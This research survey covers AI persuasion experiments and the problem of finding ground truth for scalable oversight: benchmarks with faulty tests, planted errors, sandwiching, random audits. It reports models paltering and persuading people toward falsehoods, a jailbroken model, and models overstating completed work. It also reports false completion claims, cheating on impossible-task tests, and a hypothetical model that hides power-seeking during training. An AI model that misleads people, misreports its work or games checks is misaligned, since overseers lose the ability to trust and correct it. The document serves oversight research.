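Telling the model to be accurate made it less persuasive for the theory than against it. It raised belief by only 4.8 points when arguing for the theory, but remained about as effective as before when arguing against it.

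Part of this drop occurred because the model did not really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. Often it began by supporting the theory and then argued against it as it brought up the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in that 15% of conversations, so the averages imply that belief rose by about (4.8 + 0.15 × 14.4) ÷ 0.85 = 8 points when the model did argue for the theory. Of the 7-point drop from the second experiment to the third, accurate arguments account for roughly 4 points and failure to argue for the theory for the other 3.

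Costello and colleagues matched the conversations in which the model complied to similar ones on the other side, and found that the case against the theory was still 3.2 points more effective (p = 0.038). Truth's advantage was therefore much smaller than the raw figures of 4.8 and 11.2 suggest.

Most of what remained was paltering. For example, a model could suggest that a government covered up the cause of a plane crash by truthfully saying that officials classified part of the report and that two witnesses changed their accounts. It could leave out that the classified pages describe military radar and that the witnesses only corrected the time of day. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but a reader would come away with a false belief.

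This is hard to catch by fact-checking. Under the accuracy instruction, the fact-checker scored the model's claims at 90 when it promoted conspiracy theories and 91 when it argued against them. The earlier models didn't depend on constant lying either. Among the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4 points with the jailbroken model, 9.7 with the standard one and 8.2 under the accuracy instruction.

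Costello and colleagues take the third experiment as a sign that the model could have avoided its earlier false claims, since it avoided such claims when told to. This bears on intent because it suggests that the model had the information it needed to be accurate. But the researchers had asked the model to persuade people, so the experiment can't show whether a model would deliberately mislead them without such a request.

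All participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory were then told that the AI had misled them, and an AI corrected the false claims in a second conversation. In the experiment with the jailbroken model, belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the correction came within minutes and with an explicit warning that the first AI had said false things, and users who are misled in ordinary life rarely get either a quick correction or a warning.

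The correction may not have removed every effect of the first conversation. People who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point, about twice as far below as people who received the correction. But the correction focused on particular false claims, while the other conversation argued against the theory in general.

### Paid persuaders and the room to improve

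In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about equally successful at persuading people toward right and wrong answers. The quiz also included human persuaders, who earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude and replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories.

The table shows how accuracy changed compared with people who took the quiz alone. The last two columns show the gain divided by the share of questions people got wrong on their own, and the loss divided by the share they got right.

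| Persuader | Gain | Loss | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 points | 15.1 points | 41% | 22% |
| Paid humans | 7.8 points | 7.8 points | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 points | 17.5 points | 34% | 23% |

Claude was better than the paid humans both at helping people and at misleading them. Its messages were much longer, averaging 70 words per question compared with 14, and Liu and colleagues found that it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". The use of such words was the only feature of its language that clearly helped explain its lead over people, and it has nothing to do with whether a claim is true.

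The columns give conflicting evidence on whether truth had an advantage in this quiz. The gains and losses suggest that it had none, or even a disadvantage. But in the last two columns, persuaders changed a larger share of wrong answers to right than of right answers to wrong, which looks like a clear advantage for truth.

People answered about 70 to 75% of the questions correctly on their own, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. But people who know an answer are harder to move than people who are guessing, so the last two columns partly measure what quiz takers already knew. On the z scale, which adjusts for the limited room to improve, the paid humans and Claude each moved people about equally far in both directions (for the paid humans, 0.24 toward truth and 0.21 toward falsehood). DeepSeek still moved people further toward falsehood (0.49) than toward truth (0.29).

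The same pattern appears in Rahman and colleagues' results for a single adviser. Agreement rose about equally whether the adviser was right or wrong, but among people who had disagreed with it at first, 75% changed their minds to agree when it was right and 51% when it was wrong. Studies that report only one of these measures can seem to contradict each other even when their data are similar.

Liu and colleagues' quiz takers also became more resistant to bad advice. Over the ten questions, the rate at which they followed Claude fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for a wrong answer, but did not fall significantly when it argued for a right one. Catching Claude in errors may explain this, since people followed it less after questions where it had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. Their trust in the human persuaders showed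 no such change. Experience may therefore help people resist false arguments more than true ones, at least if they know enough to catch the AI in an error now and then.

### When the listener already knows something

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* examined the role of prior confidence. It pooled 677 conversations from its four experiments in which the AI disagreed with the participant and the AI's track record did not indicate whether it was right this time. Participants switched to the AI's answer 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

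Nearly all of that gap came from people who were confident beforehand. The table shows the estimated chance that someone would switch:

| Initial confidence | Was wrong, AI argued for the truth | Was right, AI argued for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Confidence protected people who were right much more than people who were wrong. A plausible reason is that confidence usually rests on real knowledge when people are right, such as a half-remembered physics lesson, and this gives them something to test the AI's argument against. When they are confidently wrong, a good explanation can reveal the mistake. People who are guessing have nothing to test either argument against. (On this study's scale, even people at 50% were leaning toward one answer.)

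The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Part of the overall advantage came from 12 conversations in which the AI gave up its assigned position. Without them, the overall difference just misses statistical significance (p = 0.053), although the link with confidence becomes stronger.

The conversations in which the AI conceded may be worth keeping, because it conceded almost only when it was defending a falsehood, which is what you would expect if lying is harder. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half the size it has on day 10. The answer is day 9, and an AI that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the sourdough question and others like it. Newer models may also be better at sticking to a false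 position, in which case the truth could lose this advantage.

The advantage of being right also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, when people got no feedback on the first four questions, the AI won over 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line hints without reasoning won over 25% when right and 32% when wrong, so the right answers were evidently no more believable on their own. The difference appeared only when the AI had to explain itself, on questions where people felt sure of their own answer.

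When other participants played the adviser, they persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. The AI in the same experiment succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. Truth therefore had an advantage of 32 percentage points with human advisers and 15 with the AI. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, truth's advantage in ordinary arguments comes partly from people being poor at defending claims they know little about. An AI that can argue fluently for anything would weaken that advantage.

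### What the truth needs in order to win

Prior confidence explains some of the disagreement between these experiments. Costello and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were unsure and found symmetry between truth and error, as the pooled analysis would predict. But prior confidence can't explain all of it, because Michael and colleagues' judges started with no idea of the answer and still did much better with an honest adviser than with a lying one. Those judges could also rely on quotations they knew to be real.

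The persuader can't alter prior knowledge or verified quotations. An opponent can serve a similar purpose by bringing up a fact the persuader left out, as when one debater mentions Concorde. This works best if the judge recognises the fact or can verify it, since a dishonest opponent can make up facts too. An instruction to be accurate restricts the persuader directly, but the persuader can still mislead with true statements (paltering).

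No experiment has yet separated these influences. Researchers could separate them by keeping the questions and the AI the same while varying whether an opponent replies and whether software verifies quotations. They would record people's confidence beforehand and choose questions that people get right about half the time. An opponent ought to help most against paltering (misleading people with true statements), because a quotation checker can't detect what a persuader has left out.

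Raters who judge AI outputs usually hear only one side. Those in Wen and colleagues' reading task heard no opponent, had no software to flag invented quotations and had little time to look them up. Under such conditions, people are not much easier to persuade toward truth than toward error.

Raters who judged programs had better evidence because the model could not fake the result of running the code, but this evidence didn't protect them much when they tried only easy inputs. Evidence that an AI can't alter favors the truth only if it covers the part that is wrong.

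## Where independent ground truth comes from and what can be done without it

Evidence that the AI can't alter makes raters harder to mislead, and researchers need the same kind of evidence to find out whether raters were misled. Researchers can run tests, ask experts, hide facts they already know, plant errors or wait for outcomes. All of these methods sometimes give wrong results, and the AI can still influence the results of most of them. For some tasks none of these methods works, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn about those tasks from results on tasks they can check.

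### Tests, experts, hidden facts, planted errors and outcomes

| Source of ground truth | Cost | How the AI's influence could leak in |
|---|---|---|
| Program tests | Low once someone has written them | The AI finds the tests or a published solution |
| Experts without time limits | High, sometimes days of skilled work per answer | Experts read the AI's argument before they decide |
| Facts hidden from the rater | Low, because researchers start with the answers | The AI helped to write the questions or the answer key |
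| Planted errors | Low, apart from checking that each one really is an error | Researchers treat the AI's original output as the correct version |
| Later outcomes | Often a long wait | The AI affects which outcomes anyone checks |

Program tests are reusable, run quickly and need no manual review, as the evaluation group METR notes in *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025). But they are often wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real changes to software projects, are broken. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so they reject correct programs, and if a rater approves one of those programs, a study will count it as an approved error. Other tests check so little that incomplete programs pass, and a study will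 then count an approved error as a right answer.

An older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had similar faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found the same fault in only 1 of 27 tasks, but METR's sample was small, and OpenAI had audited the tasks most likely to have faulty tests.

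Some models also copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026). A copied solution can still be correct, so copying distorts a measure of skill more than a study of raters. A model that could read the hidden tests would be a bigger problem for a study of raters, because it could write a program that passes them and does little else.

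Experts can catch what tests miss, but they are expensive and disagree with each other. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a model to search hundreds of pages of records for laws a company has broken, where an expert would have to read everything to produce a single label. METR asked software maintainers to review code changes without knowing who wrote them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, they would also have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of those rejections were about style, not function, so researchers have to define a correct judgment before they can measure how often experts make mistakes.

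In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks and form their own view before reading the AI's analysis. This order protects their verdicts from the AI's influence. But an automated filter had chosen the tasks, so the engineers never saw any faults the filter missed.

Ground truth based on hidden facts, such as the text of a story, has no general error rate. Mistakes come from ambiguous questions or a faulty answer key, and researchers can find many of them by giving several people full access to the facts. Outcomes can be the best evidence. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tumour, which a biopsy, surgery or long-term follow-up eventually confirms. Luck can make a single outcome misleading, as it does for hindsight ratings, and so can selection in which cases are checked. If doctors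 take biopsies only when an AI reports something suspicious, the tumours it misses may stay hidden for years, making the AI look more accurate than it is.

### Planted errors in teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) combined expert judgment with planted errors. EduPanel is an AI judge that watches teaching videos and scores them from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. To plant errors, the researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them about these changes.

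The researchers altered 34 scores and later discarded 8 of them, because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. So even when researchers introduce the errors themselves, almost a quarter may be unusable.

The experts caught 44% of the 26 remaining errors, counting an error as caught if they rated their agreement with the score at 1 or 2. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. They caught larger errors more often, with 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores.

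If anything short of disagreement counts as approval, the experts had a hit rate of 90% but also approved 56% of the errors, which is their false positive rate. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 1.1, much better than guessing. They could well do worse on an AI's natural mistakes, because the screening had removed errors that they couldn't settle from the video.

Experts who missed an error rarely changed their own score as a result. Experts revised their scores in 21% of the cases with a planted error, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the error and away from the reference answer. They had scored the videos before seeing the AI's verdict, which may have protected them.

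The weak point in Dong and colleagues' study is the reference answers, because one researcher settled them after reading the experts' blind scores, their discussion and the AI's commentary. The AI therefore influenced the standard it was measured against. To address this, Dong and colleagues added a second standard made without AI, dropping the highest and lowest of the 12 blind scores for each item and averaging the rest.

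| | Reference settled with AI commentary | Consensus made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's average error | 0.55 points | 0.85 points |
| Improvement in experts' scores after AI help | 0.14 points | 0.10 points |

Other ways of combining the blind scores gave estimates of the improvement between 0.05 and 0.10 points, so 30 to 65% of the apparent benefit of AI help depended on the choice of standard.

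Even so, the standard made without AI isn't necessarily correct. In a video about meiosis, a type of cell division, the narrator said that DNA is copied in a stage called prophase I. It is copied before division begins. The AI noticed the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. A consensus can be independent of the AI and still be wrong if the people who form it lack the relevant knowledge. The standard made without AI also favours the experts' blind scores, because it consists of them.

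A better procedure would use the AI's commentary only to decide what to check. For example, a biology textbook can settle the question of when DNA is copied, so nobody has to trust the AI or the 12 experts.

The experiment also had no group that scored the videos twice without AI help, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Agreement among the experts rose from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues count this as separate evidence that the AI made judgments more consistent. It may have, but experts who see the same suggestions can agree more even if the suggestions are wrong.

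### How wrong labels distort the false positive rate

Suppose that raters approve 30% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones, and that 5% of the answers labelled wrong are in fact right. The measured false positive rate is then:

0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 32%

An error of two points in the false positive rate hardly matters if it is the same before and after training. In the invented example of 100 answers, training raised the false positive rate from 30% to 60% and the hit rate from 70% to 90%. With 5% of the labels wrong, the measured false positive rate would rise from 32% to 61.5%, an increase of 29.5 points instead of 30.

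Label errors matter more if training changes how often they occur. A trained model might write unusual but correct programs that overly strict tests reject. If the share of mislabelled answers rose from 5% to 20%, the measured false positive rate would go from 32% to 38%, even though raters had become no easier to fool.

The calculation also assumes that raters approve mislabelled right answers as often as other right answers. They may approve them less often, because whatever made an answer look wrong to the expert could make it look wrong to the rater too. The measured rate could be from 28.5% to 33.5%, depending on how many of the mislabelled answers raters approve.

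Resnick and colleagues show how much faulty labels can distort estimates of a rater's accuracy. If 90 of 100 labels are correct and a rater agrees with 90 of the labels, the rater could be right every time and disagree only with the ten faulty labels. But the rater could also share all ten faulty verdicts and get another ten wrong, for a true accuracy of 80%. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether the rater and the labellers make the same mistakes, as well as how often the labels are wrong. They can learn this only by getting better labels for at least some of the answers.

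### How many wrong answers a study needs

Small studies can miss a real change. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of a given size if it exists. With the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the number of wrong answers needed in each group is about:

7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the false positive rates before and after training. To detect a rise from 30% to 40%, a study needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 wrong answers per group. Larger effects need far fewer. About 65 wrong answers per group would have been enough to detect the rise from 46.7% to 70.2% that Wen and colleagues found in one of their reading setups.

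These figures assume that each verdict is independent. When each rater judges many answers, a few lenient raters can shift the whole result, so researchers multiply the sample by:

1 + (verdicts per rater − 1) × correlation between verdicts by the same rater

With 20 verdicts per rater and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the study needs nearly 700 wrong answers per group. Having every rater judge answers from both groups reduces this problem, because a lenient rater then raises both rates.

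The more accurate the model, the more answers such studies have to check. If a model is right 90% of the time, researchers need 3,500 answers to find 350 wrong ones, and they have to establish the ground truth for all 3,500 because they don't know in advance which are wrong. A study comparing two groups, with 350 wrong answers in each, would need 7,000. Checking that many is easy if the answers are programs that can be tested, but close to impossible if an expert has to read hundreds of pages for each one.

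### Why a panel cannot stand in for the truth

Asking a panel of ordinary raters costs less than finding the truth, and Resnick and colleagues offer a way to compare a system with such a panel. A system's "rater equivalence" is the smallest number of people whose combined judgment does as well as the system. For example, a manager could learn that an AI moderator is about as good as two people, which is more useful than an accuracy figure alone.

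But they also prove that no panel of fixed size can always replace the truth as a standard. Even a large panel of imperfect raters will sometimes reach the wrong majority verdict, so a system that was always right would score less than 100% against it. For example, if raters recognise 80% of the positive cases and 70% of the negative ones, a system that is right 99% of the time would score 74% against a single rater and 88% against the majority of five. In one of their examples, a single rater ranks two systems correctly but a panel of three reverses the order, although this happens only under a narrow range of conditions.

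These examples assume that raters err independently. If the same argument has misled them all, rater equivalence is unreliable, because an AI judge that repeated their shared mistakes would look as good as a large panel.

Resnick and colleagues think the worst case is uncommon, because it requires a question that has a right answer, nobody who can supply that answer, and errors that do equal harm whether or not they are obvious. But research on manipulation often faces this case, because the errors that matter most are those raters don't notice. For questions with a right answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend using true labels where possible, and they note that researchers can often get them for at least part of the data. For matters of taste, they recommend scoring a system against each rater separately and averaging the scores.

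### From tasks experts can check to tasks they can't

If ground truth is available for only some tasks, the results have to carry over to the rest. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to practise for this, called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the result only at the end.

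*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early version of this kind of experiment. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Participants answered specialist exam questions, or questions about a story they had only five minutes to read, and could consult an unreliable chatbot. With its help, they scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys in place of experts. They excluded one participant per task for scoring too well unaided to count as a non-expert (89% on the stories, against 49% for the others), which left results from only eight people.

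Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model that writes software requirements, and the paper measures success by how close they come to what expert supervision achieves. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other studies of people working with AI have found gains that depend heavily on the task.

Cotra argues that methods that let non-experts match experts in several fields have a good chance of working where there are no experts. The argument holds only if the methods themselves contain no expert knowledge.

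Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are much less confident. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* concerns tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding from a set of experiments whether a new AI is safe. Researchers can't measure whether success on checkable tasks carries over to these tasks, because they can't score the model's work on them. Some people point out that models trained largely on checkable tasks also write well, although no program can grade good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly reliably, so it isn't an example of a task on which their judgment is systematically wrong.

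Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss, so a reviewer's record of catching ordinary errors may be a poor guide to how well they catch the errors that remain.

A model might also behave differently because nobody can check its work. Cotra discusses an extreme case, in which a model seeks power but acts helpfully during training. She concedes that sandwiching isn't designed to reveal this, but she expects milder cases to appear first, and researchers could study those.

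Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives some evidence of a milder problem. It describes first-hand experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often exaggerated what they had done and glossed over steps they had skipped. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program. One person's experience can't separate those causes, and a model may cut corners because a task is hard rather than because the work is hard to check. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, the model typically admitted immediately that it hadn't. Asking this is an easy test to try when there is no ground truth, although it would not work on a model determined to deceive.

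Researchers can also use impossible tasks, because any claim to have completed one must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible programming tasks. In 29% of attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45%.

### Random audits

Developers could address the worry about unchecked work by choosing a small share of tasks at random after the AI has answered them, and having experts check those answers thoroughly. The AI couldn't behave well only on the checked tasks, because it couldn't tell which ones they would be. Bowkis and colleagues make the related suggestion that continuing to train a model on data from real use narrows the gap between training and deployment, though they worry less about that gap than about tasks nobody can score.

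Audits also give a fair estimate of how often the AI is wrong. If experts find 50 errors in 1,000 randomly chosen answers, the error rate across all answers is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%, provided the experts catch every error.

Using audits to discourage misleading answers is harder. Suppose a misleading answer earns one point more than an honest one if nobody catches it, and experts audit 2% of answers and catch 90% of the misleading ones they see. The chance of being caught is 1.8%, so the penalty must exceed about 55 points. If the experts catch only 44%, as in *EduPanel*, it must exceed about 113. If they never catch some kind of error, no penalty will be enough to discourage it, and training will favour it over the kinds they do catch.

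Random audits therefore address only part of the objection. They work for tasks that experts could check but usually don't have time to. If no expert could check a certain type of task, an audit gives no basis for reward or penalty, and an AI might learn to recognise such tasks.

### Tasks beyond any expert

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025, argues that systems smarter than people are so hard to oversee because there is no ground truth, but that models had not yet reached that point. Theorists have already been working on the problem. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, a checker can return a model to an earlier state and question it again, without the model remembering the previous conversation. The proofs in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) apply when the checker can describe the calculation but is too weak to carry it out. They don't cover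 tasks that people don't know how to do at all. There is also little experience to learn from, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Partial knowledge is sometimes enough to measure accuracy. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers questions that no single expert can answer, but for which specialists can say that some options are definitely wrong. Suppose each medical question has ten possible diagnoses, and a specialist rules out one of the nine wrong ones, chosen at random. When the AI picks a wrong diagnosis, there is a one in nine chance that it's the one the specialist ruled out. If the AI picks the excluded diagnosis on 3% of questions, it must be wrong on about 27% of them, although nobody has identified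 the right answer to any question. The specialists must not see the AI's answer first, and the method needs a fixed list of options, which a long report or a research plan doesn't have.

Researchers can look for errors without human labels by comparing different models. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, a model of the same size from another family was as good at detecting errors as a much stronger model. On open-ended questions that require looking up facts, the stronger model did better. Models often share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that an answer is right, but researchers can use disagreements to decide which answers experts should check.

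Bowkis and colleagues suggest two stand-ins for tasks that nobody can check. One is to give non-experts work that only experts can judge, much as in sandwiching. The other is to use research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. The model has to make the same uncertain judgments as the original researchers, but the experimenters already know how the work turned out. The supply of such problems is limited because each new model's training data includes more of the answers. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose using older, weaker models for some of these experiments. This gives researchers more solved problems to use, but they have to guess how a stronger model would behave.
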